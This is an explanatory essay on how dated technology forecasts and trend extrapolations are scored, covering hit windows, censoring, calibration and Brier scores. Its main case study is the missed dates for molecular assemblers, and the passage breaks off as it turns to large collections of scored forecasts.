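# The track record of dated technology predictions, and what missed dates say about forecasts from exponential trends

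## Two ways of forecasting a technology, and how each is scored

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform, or how quickly people will adopt it. Forecasters have put dates on fusion power, cures for diseases, and machines that build things molecule by molecule. Many of those dates have passed without the technology arriving, or have moved further into the future. Over the same decades, some measured quantities, such as the processing power of computers, grew exponentially, doubling at roughly regular intervals. Forecasters have extended such curves to predict when technologies that do not exist yet will arrive. If dates for a technology keep passing, should people trust forecasts from exponential trends less?

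Predicting when something will be invented is different from drawing a curve through measurements, and the two kinds of forecast fail in different ways. What we can learn from a failed forecast therefore depends partly on which kind it was.

### Milestones and trends

A milestone is a technological event that either has or has not happened, such as the first working molecular assembler. A molecular assembler is a proposed nanoscale machine that would build products by positioning reactive molecules under programmed control. People have predicted dates for the first one, although the chemist Richard Smalley held that such machines were impossible. K. Eric Drexler defended the idea in a 2003 open letter to Smalley.

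A forecast's target date is the year by which the forecaster says a milestone will be reached. Its horizon is the number of years from when the forecast is made to the target date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a horizon of ten years.

Such dates often come from expert judgement. A common way to collect it is the Delphi survey, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed after the Second World War. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers send back a summary of the group's answers, and each expert may then revise their own. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), this continues until the answers settle or a set number of rounds is complete, and the result is usually a median. Anonymity keeps a forceful personality from swaying the panel. Some critics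 think the pressure towards consensus suppresses useful dissent.

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster takes a quantity measured over time and projects its past rate of change forward. The forecast gives a level for each future year, such as "four times today's processing speed in four years", without specifying any invention. The method assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it, and the National Research Council warned that extrapolation becomes much less useful once those drivers change.

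### Turning a trend into a date

To turn a trend into a dated milestone, a forecaster must also assume a threshold, the level of the measured quantity at which the milestone will arrive. The predicted date is the year the curve reaches that threshold.

Call the present level *x*, the threshold *M* and the doubling time *d*. After *t* years of steady growth the level is *x* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting that equal to *M* and solving for *t* gives *t* = *d* × log₂(*M*/*x*), so

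**target date = now + *d* × log₂(*M*/*x*)**

The logarithm simply counts the doublings still to come, and *d* turns that count into years.

As an invented example, suppose that in 2000 the best machine of some kind can place 5 parts a second, that this rate doubles every two years, and that engineers expect a practical factory process once it reaches 320. Going from 5 to 320 is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings. At two years each, they take twelve years, so the target date is 2012.

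The formula requires a quantity that people have measured for long enough to show a doubling time. It also assumes that the doubling time stays the same until the quantity reaches the threshold, and that the threshold corresponds to the milestone. The last assumption is the easiest to forget. New data each year will show whether the growth is continuing, but nobody can test the threshold until the milestone arrives, or until the quantity reaches the threshold and the milestone doesn't arrive. The machine in the example might place exactly 320 parts a second in 2012, as forecast, and still be useless in a factory because it drops one part in ten. The date would then be wrong even though the trend forecast was exactly right.

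A change in the rate causes error in a different way. Suppose the machine's speed doubles every two years until 2006, when it places 40 parts a second, and every four years after that. A forecaster working in 2006 from the old rate predicts that it will reach the threshold in 2012. By 2010 the machine places 80 parts a second, two doublings short of the threshold, and a forecaster who has noticed the slowdown predicts 2018.

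That is a receding date, a target date that moves later as time passes. Its slip rate is the number of years the target date moved, divided by the years between the two forecasts. Here the date moved six years in four, a slip rate of 1.5. At a slip rate of 1, the milestone always stays the same number of years away. A negative rate means the date is moving earlier. If the machine keeps doubling every four years after 2010, the target date stays at 2018 and the slip rate falls to zero. A rate computed from only two forecasts can therefore mislead, because a single correction and the first of many delays can give the same rate.

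### Scoring a date

The simplest way to score a dated forecast is to check whether the event happened near the target date, usually within a "hit window" of years that counts as correct. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, commissioned by the Open Philanthropy Project, set the window at 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the target date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so an event from 1997 to 2003 is a hit. If a forecaster named a range of years, the study used that range as the window. Fye and coworkers used the same 30% rule in 2013, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018).

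The window grows with the horizon, which seems fair because the distant future is harder to date, but it also gives a thirty-year forecast a window eighteen years wide. Mullins acknowledged that the 30% is a matter of judgement. To see how much the results depended on it, the study repeated the scoring with windows ranging from the exact year to the full length of the horizon.

A hit window throws away information: an event one year outside it counts the same as an event forty years outside. The signed date error keeps the distance. It is the year of the event minus the target date, so it is positive when the event came later than forecast and negative when it came earlier. For the 1990 forecast the two measures work out like this:

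| The event happens in | Hit or miss | Signed date error, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | miss | −4 |
| 1998 | hit | −2 |
| 2003 | hit | +3 |
| 2009 | miss | +9 |
| no year up to the end of 2026 | miss | more than +26 |

The average signed error over many forecasts shows whether the forecasters tended to be optimistic or pessimistic about timing. It is a poor measure of their precision, because an event six years late and another six years early average out to zero. Mullins therefore also reported the size of the error regardless of its sign, which averages six years in this example.

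Unresolved forecasts, in the last row of the table, are hard to score because their events have not happened yet, so we know only the minimum date error. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they call it censoring. For those patients, researchers know only a lower limit on the time to the event (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003, *Survival Analysis Part II*).

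Mullins counted an event that had not happened as a failure, and calculated date errors only for events that had. Both choices are reasonable, but the second can understate the average error. Suppose six of ten forecast events happened, on average one year late, and the other four are still outstanding twenty years after their target dates. The average error is one year for the six but at least 8.6 years for all ten, and the latter rises every year that the four remain outstanding. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a guide to studying how long artificial joints last, recommends keeping such cases in the analysis, because a joint that surgeons have not yet replaced is known to have lasted at least this long.

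Another way to treat an open forecast is to give it a grade of its own. Richard Albright did this in 2002 with a panel of eight experts, who judged a hundred forecasts for the year 2000 from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the five grades: 1 "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet", 4 "Oops" and 5 "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. Compared with a hit window, this scale penalizes a forecast less when the event still looks likely, but it depends more on the judges' opinions.

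Scoring a forecast requires judges to tell whether the event happened, and often they can't. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which doesn't define "reliable". Mullins found a 1964 forecast that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been around since 1942. The forecasters presumably meant something else, but the wording is too vague to tell what. The study used a standard lexicon to interpret vague terms consistently and excluded forecasts hedged with words like "perhaps".

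### Scoring a trend

Scorers can check a trend extrapolation sooner and more often than a milestone forecast, because it implies a level for every future year. They can make the first check at the next measurement, whereas a twenty-year milestone forecast may give them nothing to check for two decades.

A ratio is the natural measure of error in a forecast of exponential growth. If the forecast level was 80 and the measured level is 40, the forecast was too high by a factor of two, or one doubling. This error can also be stated in years, because if growth continues at the forecast rate, the technology will reach each later threshold one doubling time late.

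A backtest can score a forecasting method without waiting for new measurements. The researcher applies the method only to data up to some past year, say 1980, and compares its forecasts with what followed. Repeating this from many starting years and for many technologies produces a large set of errors at each forecast horizon. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) also compares the spread of these errors at each horizon with the spread its statistical model predicts. To judge whether a mismatch could be due to chance, the study generates many artificial copies of the dataset and runs the same procedure on each.

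This test is more demanding than checking whether a curve was right. An extrapolation can miss badly twenty years out and still pass if the method predicted errors of that size.

### Why a date needs a probability

The same standard is hard to apply to a date given without a probability. "Fusion power by 2000" might mean that the forecaster was nearly certain, thought 2000 was the most likely single year, or would have bet on it at even odds. A miss would count heavily against the forecaster only in the first case. Muehlhauser points out that someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. Most of the old long-range forecasts he looked at came with no stated confidence, or with a word like "likely", which people use for very different probabilities. Some surveys do collect probabilities. *The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies*,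 a Delphi-type survey from George Washington University, has its panel estimate a year for each advance together with a probability.

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out in *Calibration of Probabilities* that if a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it fails to happen, that alone does not show the forecast was wrong. But a forecaster who gives a 70% chance to each of 10,000 statements, only 25 of which prove true, is badly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, over the long run, statements given a 70% chance come true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time is overconfident.

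Calibration also applies to dates. For each milestone, a forecaster can give the years by which it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having happened. If the forecaster is calibrated, about a quarter of the milestones in a long list will happen by the first of their three years, half by the second and three quarters by the third. A forecaster who sets the three years too close together is overconfident about timing, even if the middle one is well placed on average.

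However, a forecaster may be well calibrated just by always quoting the base rate, which is how often forecasts or events of a given kind have come true in the past. Such forecasts don't show which technologies will arrive. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of methods for merging forecasts, therefore pairs calibration with sharpness, or how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. A range of five years is sharper than a range of fifty. The review favours scoring rules that reward both, particularly proper ones, under which forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe.

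The Brier score is the best-known example. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and says so, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50% would raise it to 0.25.

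Scoring should also account for difficulty, because anyone can make many correct forecasts by predicting easy things. Muehlhauser therefore wants a baseline for comparison, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight continuation of the previous trend. Most old forecasts have no such baseline.

A forecaster can also express a belief about timing without naming a date by giving a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. The term comes from the same branch of statistics as censoring. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that the hazard and the probability that the event has not happened by a given time determine each other. With a steady hazard of 5% a year, the chance that a milestone is still missing after ten years is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Ten years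 without the milestone would not discredit this forecast, because the forecaster considered that outcome more likely than not.

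## The dates given for molecular assemblers, and what happened

K. Eric Drexler popularized the molecular assembler in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined something like a factory, but smaller than a living cell. In his description, reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), nanomachines sit on a molecular framework, conveyor belts carry parts between them, and arms on the outside build copies of the whole device. An advanced model might contain a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts.

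Nobody had built a molecular assembler by December 2026. Forecasters had been predicting dates for one for forty years, and most of those dates had passed.

### The first dates

Accounts of the timing given in *Engines of Creation* disagree. Later writers often say the book forecast the assembler in thirty years, which would be 2016. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed it for *Technology Review*, reported that Drexler expected the developments in under fifty years, and said he agreed. A thirty-year forecast from 1986 has a 30% hit window of 2007 to 2025, so that version has failed. "Under fifty years" sets only an upper limit, so it can't be judged wrong until 2036. The *New York Times* reviewer expected a long wait but didn't estimate how long. He pointed out that evolution had needed about two billion years to get from early proteins to anything as complex as a nerve cell.

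Drexler was wary of dates. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, which he co-wrote, called the timetable for nanotechnology unpredictable and asked whether it would take ten years or fifty. The text comes from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote the field. It also quotes Patrick Arnett, an IBM researcher who expected transistors to shrink to the atomic scale around 2020 if the industry stayed on its curve. Others, for instance in 1993, used such curves to date nanotechnology. But Arnett's curve projects only the size of transistors, which can't build anything, so using it to date assemblers also requires assuming that they will arrive when transistors reach a certain size.

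Politicians and journalists kept asking for dates anyway. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what advances he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of support that biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler said this was one of the hardest questions to answer, because he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would solve a series of problems. Then he gave his usual answer, that fifteen years "would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications".

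That points to 2007, nine years before the 2016 date that later writers take from the book. The forecast is also hard to judge, because Gore's question assumed generous funding, which never came, and "would not be surprising" could mean a 20% chance or a 60% one. Large-scale applications would presumably come some time after the first working assembler, so the answer implies a date before 2007 for the assembler itself. Eisenhart (1992), an interview with Drexler in *Nanotechnology*, opens with a forecast of a desktop appliance that can make anything, but gives no date for it.

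### Five dates in *Wired*

The clearest set of dates comes from 1995, when *Wired* published five researchers' estimates for the first molecular assembler. The five were the chemists Robert Birge and Richard Smalley, the materials scientist Donald Brenner, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, and Drexler. Their dates ranged from 2000 to 2025, with a mean of 2011.

| Forecaster | Target date | Horizon in years | Hit window (30%) | Result by December 2026 | Signed date error so far |
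|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 2000 | 5 | mid-1998 to mid-2001 | miss | at least +26 |
| Birge | 2005 | 10 | 2002 to 2008 | miss | at least +21 |
| Hall | 2010 | 15 | mid-2005 to mid-2014 | miss | at least +16 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 20 | 2009 to 2021 | miss | at least +11 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 30 | 2016 to 2034 | open | at least +1 |

Four of the five forecasts have missed. Brenner's, which gave the latest date, remains open until 2034. With the widest window that Mullins tried, which extends the full length of the forecast's horizon on either side of the date, Drexler's forecast would also stay open, until 2035, but Smalley, Birge and Hall would still have missed. On average, the five dates are at least fifteen years too early, and that average grows by a year for each year that passes without an assembler.

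Still, these four misses are much weaker evidence than four misses on different technologies would be. All five men were predicting the same milestone, or thought they were, so a single unforeseen obstacle to building the assembler could have caused all four misses.

Smalley gave the earliest date, five years out, but later became the assembler's most prominent critic. He set out his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001, just after the window for his prediction to count as a hit had closed. The chemistry journalist Rudy Baum, introducing the *Drexler Smalley Debate* in 2003, wrote that Smalley had a dramatically different conception of nanotechnology, one that did not include molecular assemblers.

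He may have changed his mind, or his 1995 date may have been for a different device, since people in the field meant very different things by its basic terms. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) asked several of them what "nanotechnology" was. Howard Craighead, who directed the National Nanofabrication Facility at Cornell, meant using chip-making techniques to produce ever smaller devices. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, meant synthetic organic chemistry, the precise arrangement of atoms for an exacting purpose. Drexler meant self-replicating microscopic robots controlled by tiny mechanical computers. Craighead's and Danheiser's versions already existed. Keiper (2003) was still complaining in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* that scientists used the word for two distinct fields, one that might improve the world and another that might remake or destroy it.

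The spread of the five dates supports the same conclusion. The longest horizon is six times the shortest, a wide gap for specialists looking at the same laboratory results. A chemist who took an "assembler" to be any molecule that positions other molecules for a reaction could reasonably have said 2000, but nobody who was thinking of Drexler's factory, with its conveyor belts and ten thousand moving parts, should have expected it within five years. In 1997, two years after the table appeared, Pescovitz reported in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that practical applications of the whole approach were still scarce.

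### Dates with probabilities attached

Much of the forecasting in the later 1990s came from the Extropians, an online circle of technological optimists that attracted both Drexler and Hall's fellow enthusiasts. In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others gave the group's journal their best estimates of when a list of advances would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and machines that would mine asteroids and copy themselves. Those estimates are poor evidence about the assembler, since a machine could do both without positioning individual molecules.

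Another member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the few forecasters discussed here who stated probabilities. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and even odds of arriving by 2012, assuming that progress continued at its current rate and nobody intervened. He described these figures as an interpolation of expert guesses, adjusted for developments since 1995, and the guess he cited was Drexler's 2015 from *Wired*. His forecast therefore partly repeats the table above and should not count as new evidence.

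By his own numbers, there was at most a 5% chance that the world would reach 2021 without nanotechnology, which it did. A forecast of at least 95% for "nanotechnology by the end of 2020" therefore gets a Brier score of at least 0.95², or 0.90. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. One miss can't show that he was badly calibrated, but it counts against him far more than against Birge or Hall, who never said how sure they were.

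His dates were also moving earlier. In the same document he writes that the even-odds year "may be 2010, or earlier", citing reported breakthroughs and announced massive investments, and elsewhere he suggests that the deadline for dealing with nanotechnology might be nearer 2005. If the investments he had in mind included the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in January 2000, they were a misleading signal, because the money went to other work that was also called nanotechnology.

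These dates led Yudkowsky to set an early target for his own project, which was to build an artificial intelligence smarter than people. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war fought with it, and he wanted to build the AI before that happened. He aimed for 2010, and preferably 2005, although at the rate of progress at the time he did not expect AI until 2020.

In a message of March 1999, which den Otter (1999) quoted on the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". Separately, he gave 2003 as the earliest date for a nanotechnological war and "before 2015" as the most realistic estimate. People sometimes cite these figures as a forecast of over 70% for the years 2003 to 2015, and a recent satirical post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, turned them into a 70% or higher chance of human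 extinction from nanotechnology. But the 30% was an estimate of survival from all causes, with no end date, and the two years were guesses about a war. Neither is a probability that an assembler would exist by 2015. The figures to score for that are in *The Plan to Singularity*.

Another subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, told the list that to an outsider its members were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky replied that nobody doubts a 1% chance of the Earth's destruction, and asked why it shouldn't be 10%, 70% or 95%. He added that no mysterious protective field was going to save people from their own mistakes. This is a fair argument for taking a danger seriously, but it doesn't justify the figure of 70%, because it would support any number equally well.

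Ben Garfinkel revisited these forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quoting another of Yudkowsky's essays from the time. In it, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and said he believed Drexler's ballpark figure was by then 2013. He cited laboratory demonstrations that machines could make arbitrary DNA sequences and that probes could position single atoms and even form bonds between them. Garfinkel acknowledges that he deliberately chose poor predictions and that Yudkowsky was around twenty when he wrote this. The demonstrations were all real, but Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that it was a short step from placing one atom to running a factory.

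### Dates after 2000

Zyvex Labs, the successor to a firm that set out in 1997 to build an assembler, also predicted in an undated white paper that nanotechnology was almost certain to arrive within twenty years, and possibly much sooner with directed research. The exact deadline is unknown, but if the paper is no older than that firm, it fell in 2017 or later. On the panel that *Byte* magazine assembled in 1996, Marc Andreessen of Netscape expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to hold through 2020 and then give way to a discontinuous improvement. Sullivan (1996) listed his answer among those that mentioned nanotechnology.

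The most confident late forecast came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that studied the technology's risks. In 2006 it projected molecular manufacturing as "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020", according to *Predicting the Future*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In the same passage, the group said it had solid grounds for the estimate but did not claim to predict the future. Both dates passed without molecular manufacturing. The 2020 miss is much worse because "almost certainly" left little room for error.

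Also in 2006, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote an endorsement for the twentieth-anniversary edition of Drexler's book. He saw a clear roadmap "over the next couple of decades" to the full realization of Drexler's concept. Two decades puts the central date at 2026, which has arrived without a molecular assembler. The hit window for a twenty-year horizon runs from 2020 to 2032, so Kurzweil's forecast, like Brenner's, is still open.

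Drexler's own letter in that edition, Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, contains no date. The nearest it comes is the remark that abilities of this magnitude "may arrive sooner than most would expect". His earlier figures, put in order, look like this:

| Said in | Date | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2016, or some time before 2036 | later writers' account, or Moravec's |
| 1992 | 2007 | large-scale applications, given support like biotechnology's |
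| 1995 | 2015 | first assembler, in *Wired* |
| about 1999 | 2013 | a ballpark figure, as Yudkowsky reported it |
| 2006 | none | |

Drexler's date for the assembler moved two years earlier between 1995 and 1999, a slip rate of −0.5, rather than staying fifteen or twenty years away. If his 1986 date is taken as 2016, the rate from 1986 to 1999 is about −0.2. Both rates are rough, because the terms changed from one forecast to the next and two of the figures are second-hand. Other forecasts show much the same pattern. The mean in *Wired* was 2011, Yudkowsky's even-odds year was 2012 and then 2010, and in 2006 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology still said 2015. The dates stayed in the same narrow range for over a decade as those years approached, and then Drexler, at least, stopped offering new ones.

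Calculating a slip rate requires at least two forecasts. Studies of receding dates therefore tend to include technologies whose supporters keep announcing new dates, and to overlook those, like molecular assemblers, whose forecasters stopped giving dates.

Hall comes closest to an exception. Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised*, an unsigned essay that is apparently his, appeared in about 2009, roughly a year before the date he had given *Wired*. It sets no new date, but it says that a base of nanoscale machinery was probably less than five "generations" away, each a fourfold reduction in the size of the machines, and elsewhere it allows four years for each generation. Those figures imply an assembler-like technology by about 2029 at the latest if somebody had started a well-funded programme at once, but nobody did.

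### What exists in 2026

Scientists can move single atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM wrote the company's name in 35 xenon atoms using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a tip so fine that the current through it depends on the atom underneath. Xenon atoms are easy to drag with the tip because they bond with almost nothing. Mechanosynthesis is harder. It means making a chemical bond by mechanically pressing the reacting parts together instead of letting them meet by chance in a solution. Researchers had done that too by the time Yudkowsky wrote in 1999, and he remembered when people were still arguing over whether it was possible.

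Precision of movement is no longer the obstacle. According to the Foresight Institute essay, ordinary, full-size actuators could already position things to about half an angstrom, a fraction of the width of an atom. But nobody has a machine that performs such operations reliably by the million and makes the parts for another machine like itself. The assembler described in 1986 was supposed to have a million atoms and thousands of moving parts, compared with 35 atoms and no moving parts in the IBM logo.

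Progress has been much faster with biological materials. Drexler reported that by 2006 designing and making a new protein had gone from an idea to a few weeks' work, and researchers could design and make a three-dimensional DNA structure of a million atoms in one working day. Protein design has since become a mature field, and work on it earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. These structures mostly assemble themselves, though. The designer chooses a sequence, and thermal motion in water, rather than an assembler's arm, moves the pieces until they fit together.

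In 2017, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described something closer to an arm, a "programmable" molecular machine. Chemical signals made it carry a molecule to either of two active sites, and the order of the steps determined which of four products it made. But it makes only variants of one small molecule, has no conveyor belts, can't build anything like itself, and didn't change how people manufacture goods. It falls far short of the description that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, and Drexler's date should stand as a miss. A generous judge could still call it an assembler, because it positions reactive molecules under programmed control. Drexler's 2015 and Brenner's 2025 would then both be hits in the *Wired* table, since 2017 lies inside each window. Two of the five scores therefore depend on how an assembler is defined, which makes the table less exact than it looks.

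The Foresight Institute set a stricter test in 1996 with its Feynman Grand Prize. It offers $250,000 to whoever builds both a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side and a computing device that fits inside a still smaller cube and can add two eight-bit numbers. Nobody is known to have claimed the prize. A forecast that someone would win it by a given date would have been easy to score.

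The products that shops sell as nanotechnology have little to do with molecular assemblers. According to Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing*, the term has come to mean little more than small-particle chemistry, found in motor oils, sunscreens, ski wax and a gold face cream priced at $420.

### Did the physics forbid it?

The simplest explanation for the missed dates is that a molecular assembler can't work. Smalley argued this on two grounds. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each of them. The fingers are made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger firmly enough to be carried may not come off.

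Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He said an assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it up to a workpiece, much as a ribosome, the protein-making machine in every living cell, brings amino acids into position. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry does not make steel or silicon chips. He argued that an assembler like a ribosome could make only what life can make, and that Drexler still had to say what would do the enzyme's job in one that worked dry. Drexler said he meant the dry kind, with machinery in place of the enzyme.

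The ribosome refutes any claim that molecules can't build things under programmed control, but it doesn't show that a dry, rigid equivalent can build diamond. Drexler's case for that rested on calculation. After the exchange, he wrote that Smalley "had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press". This is partly fair, but it also narrows the claim he was defending. Open Philanthropy, which reviewed the subject as a possible area for grants, reports that Drexler considered the phrase "atom by atom" an inaccurate popularization, and that he blamed misunderstanding for the criticism from Smalley, the Royal Society and the physicist Richard Jones. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), he acknowledged having used "universal assembler" as a section heading in *Engines of Creation*, but said he had never argued that assemblers could be universal in the strong sense.

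Jones's objection is harder to dismiss than Smalley's objection about fingers. At the scale of nanometres, heat keeps everything in violent motion and surfaces stick to one another. Cells exploit both effects, and Jones thinks that successful nanomachines will have to do the same, which would make them soft and wet, unlike clockwork. Defenders of clockwork-like designs reply that a designer can suppress the jitter by using more energy. If a mechanism uses an energy *E* on each forward step, the chance that heat knocks it backwards is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *kT* is the typical thermal energy. At twenty times *kT*, that is about one step in 500 million, so a machine taking a million steps a second would still slip about once every eight minutes. At thirty times *kT*, it would go months between slips.

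Designers therefore seem able to limit the effects of thermal noise by using more energy. Contamination may be a harder problem. Stray gas molecules settle on reactive surfaces even in a very good vacuum, and one in the wrong place changes how the neighbouring atoms bond. A tip meant to pick up a single atom can also come away with a clump of unpredictable size. The usual answer is that a nanoscale factory could tolerate many failures as long as it made new parts faster than it lost old ones. Living things do this, but whether Drexler's designs could depends on error rates that nobody has measured, because nobody has built the machine.

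A National Research Council committee reached much the same position in 2006, after Congress asked for a review of the national programme. According to Drexler, the committee reviewed his technical analysis, concluded that figures such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and recommended experiments.

### Or did nobody try?

Drexler's supporters mostly blame a lack of funding. The US launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 with a budget in the billions, but by Drexler's account its organisers invited no speaker on molecular manufacturing and spent "not one dime" on it. He says researchers working on particles and coatings were afraid of being associated with his 1986 picture of self-replicating assemblers, which popular culture had turned into swarms of "nanobots" that would eat the world. The Foresight Institute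 similarly says that Smalley, then the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, feared for its government funding after the computer scientist Bill Joy published an alarmed article about such technologies in *Wired* in April 2000.

These accounts come from the losing side and deserve some skepticism, but their central claim is largely undisputed. The large budgets for "nanotechnology" paid for materials science and chemistry, and nobody ran a programme to build an assembler on anything like the scale Gore had assumed in his question.

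The essay apparently by Hall considers whether funding would have produced molecular assemblers if someone had spent a billion dollars a year from 1989. It starts from the physicist Richard Feynman's proposal to use a set of remote-controlled hands to build a quarter-size set, then use those to build a set a quarter of that size, and so on. In 1960 William McClellan won a prize from Feynman for an electric motor with a radius of 195 microns. Drexler later designed one, on paper, with a radius of 195 nanometres, which is a thousand times smaller. Five rounds of shrinking would cover that difference, since 4⁵ is 1,024. Twenty years would allow four years for each round, and a billion dollars a year would pay for a thousand teams of five. The essay suggests that the chance of success by the time it was written would have been at least 50%.

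The arithmetic is correct, and like any forecast from a trend, it multiplies the number of steps left by the time each step takes. But the author got the four years by dividing the time available by the number of steps, not by measuring anything. Nobody had completed even the first round, so there was no rate to extend and nothing to suggest that the fifth round would take as long as the first, which makes the 50% a guess. Feynman himself had called it "rather a difficult program".

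The essay's case for a plan is stronger. Its author would let a team claim a given scale only after demonstrating a complete manufacturing base at that scale, able to make its own machines. After three of the five rounds, researchers could then have said they were 60% of the way there, and outsiders could have checked. He thinks the promises went unfulfilled mainly because there was never a plan. A related argument is that *Engines of Creation* assumed a government able to run something like the Manhattan Project or Apollo, an ability the United States had lost by the 1970s.

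Lack of funding is only a limited excuse for the forecasts. Drexler's answer to Gore assumed the money would come, and it didn't, which partly excuses the 2007 date. The dates in the *Wired* table had no such condition. An unconditional forecast that a machine will exist in 2010 is a forecast about budgets and politics as well as chemistry.

Private investors did not fill the gap. An assembler might have needed ten or twenty years of research before it earned anything, and its first good use would have been to build better assemblers, quite possibly for a competitor. Chipmakers never faced this problem, because sales of each smaller transistor funded the next, whereas a half-finished assembler is worth nothing. One IBM researcher quoted in *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* said of parts about ten angstroms across that "we ship it every day and make money on it every day". The Foresight essay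 describes a related technical problem. Engineers who invent a new full-size actuator can put it straight into a machine, but a nanoscale actuator stays in the laboratory because there are no ordinary nanoscale tools to install it with. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had made the point against Drexler years earlier, saying it was like discussing how to manufacture cars in a world without lathes or drill presses.

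### What the evidence can separate

The absence of an assembler is consistent with both Smalley's explanation, that it is impossible, and Hall's, that it was neglected. Ribosomes, and now the Manchester machine, rule out only the broadest claim of impossibility. Work on DNA and proteins has progressed quickly and work on rigid machinery slowly, as Jones would have predicted. But the difference in funding could also explain this pattern, because biologists had strong reasons of their own to pay for work on DNA and proteins, while hardly anyone was paying for work on rigid machinery.

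The taboo on the subject can explain only part of the delay. Drexler wrote in 2006 that vocal rejection had gone out of fashion and that young researchers felt free to pursue ambitious goals, and twenty more years have passed. The attitudes of American officials also did not bind laboratories in Europe and Asia, where he said nanotechnology was at a similar level. If reputation had been the main barrier, some laboratory should have got noticeably further by now. A shortage of money and of intermediate products to sell would have lasted longer and applied everywhere, so it is the more believable explanation. A funded programme of the kind the Foresight essay describes, with a test at every scale, would distinguish a physical obstacle from neglect. If well-equipped teams stalled at the same stage for years, that would be evidence for the physicists.

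Drexler's remark to Gore explains the missed dates whichever side is right about the machine. He could calculate what a machine would do but had no method for calculating when anyone would build it. The economist Robin Hanson developed this point in *My Critique Of Drexler*, writing that working out the consequences of physical law can show what is possible but reveals little about how fast people will achieve it. Drexler's conclusions are consistent with technology growing at current rates for a few more centuries before it reaches the limits of nanotechnology, and also with growth falling to a tenth of that rate and continuing for millennia. Hanson guessed, 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, that the world had come about 10 to 30% of the way to those limits. At a steady pace, it would reach them between 2076 and 2256.

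## Large collections of forecasts scored after the event

A single technology, such as molecular assemblers, can be late for reasons specific to it. To see how dated forecasts usually fare, a few researchers have taken dozens or hundreds of them from old reports and checked what happened. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, they report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that range comes from differences in how they scored the forecasts.

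### Four scorings

Mullins and her team extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth*, the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and long-range studies by NASA, the United Nations and the OECD. They set eight forecasts aside as too vague and established what had happened in 435 cases. Only 128 of those were about technology. The rest covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. With the 30% hit window, 152 of the 435 were hits, or 35%.

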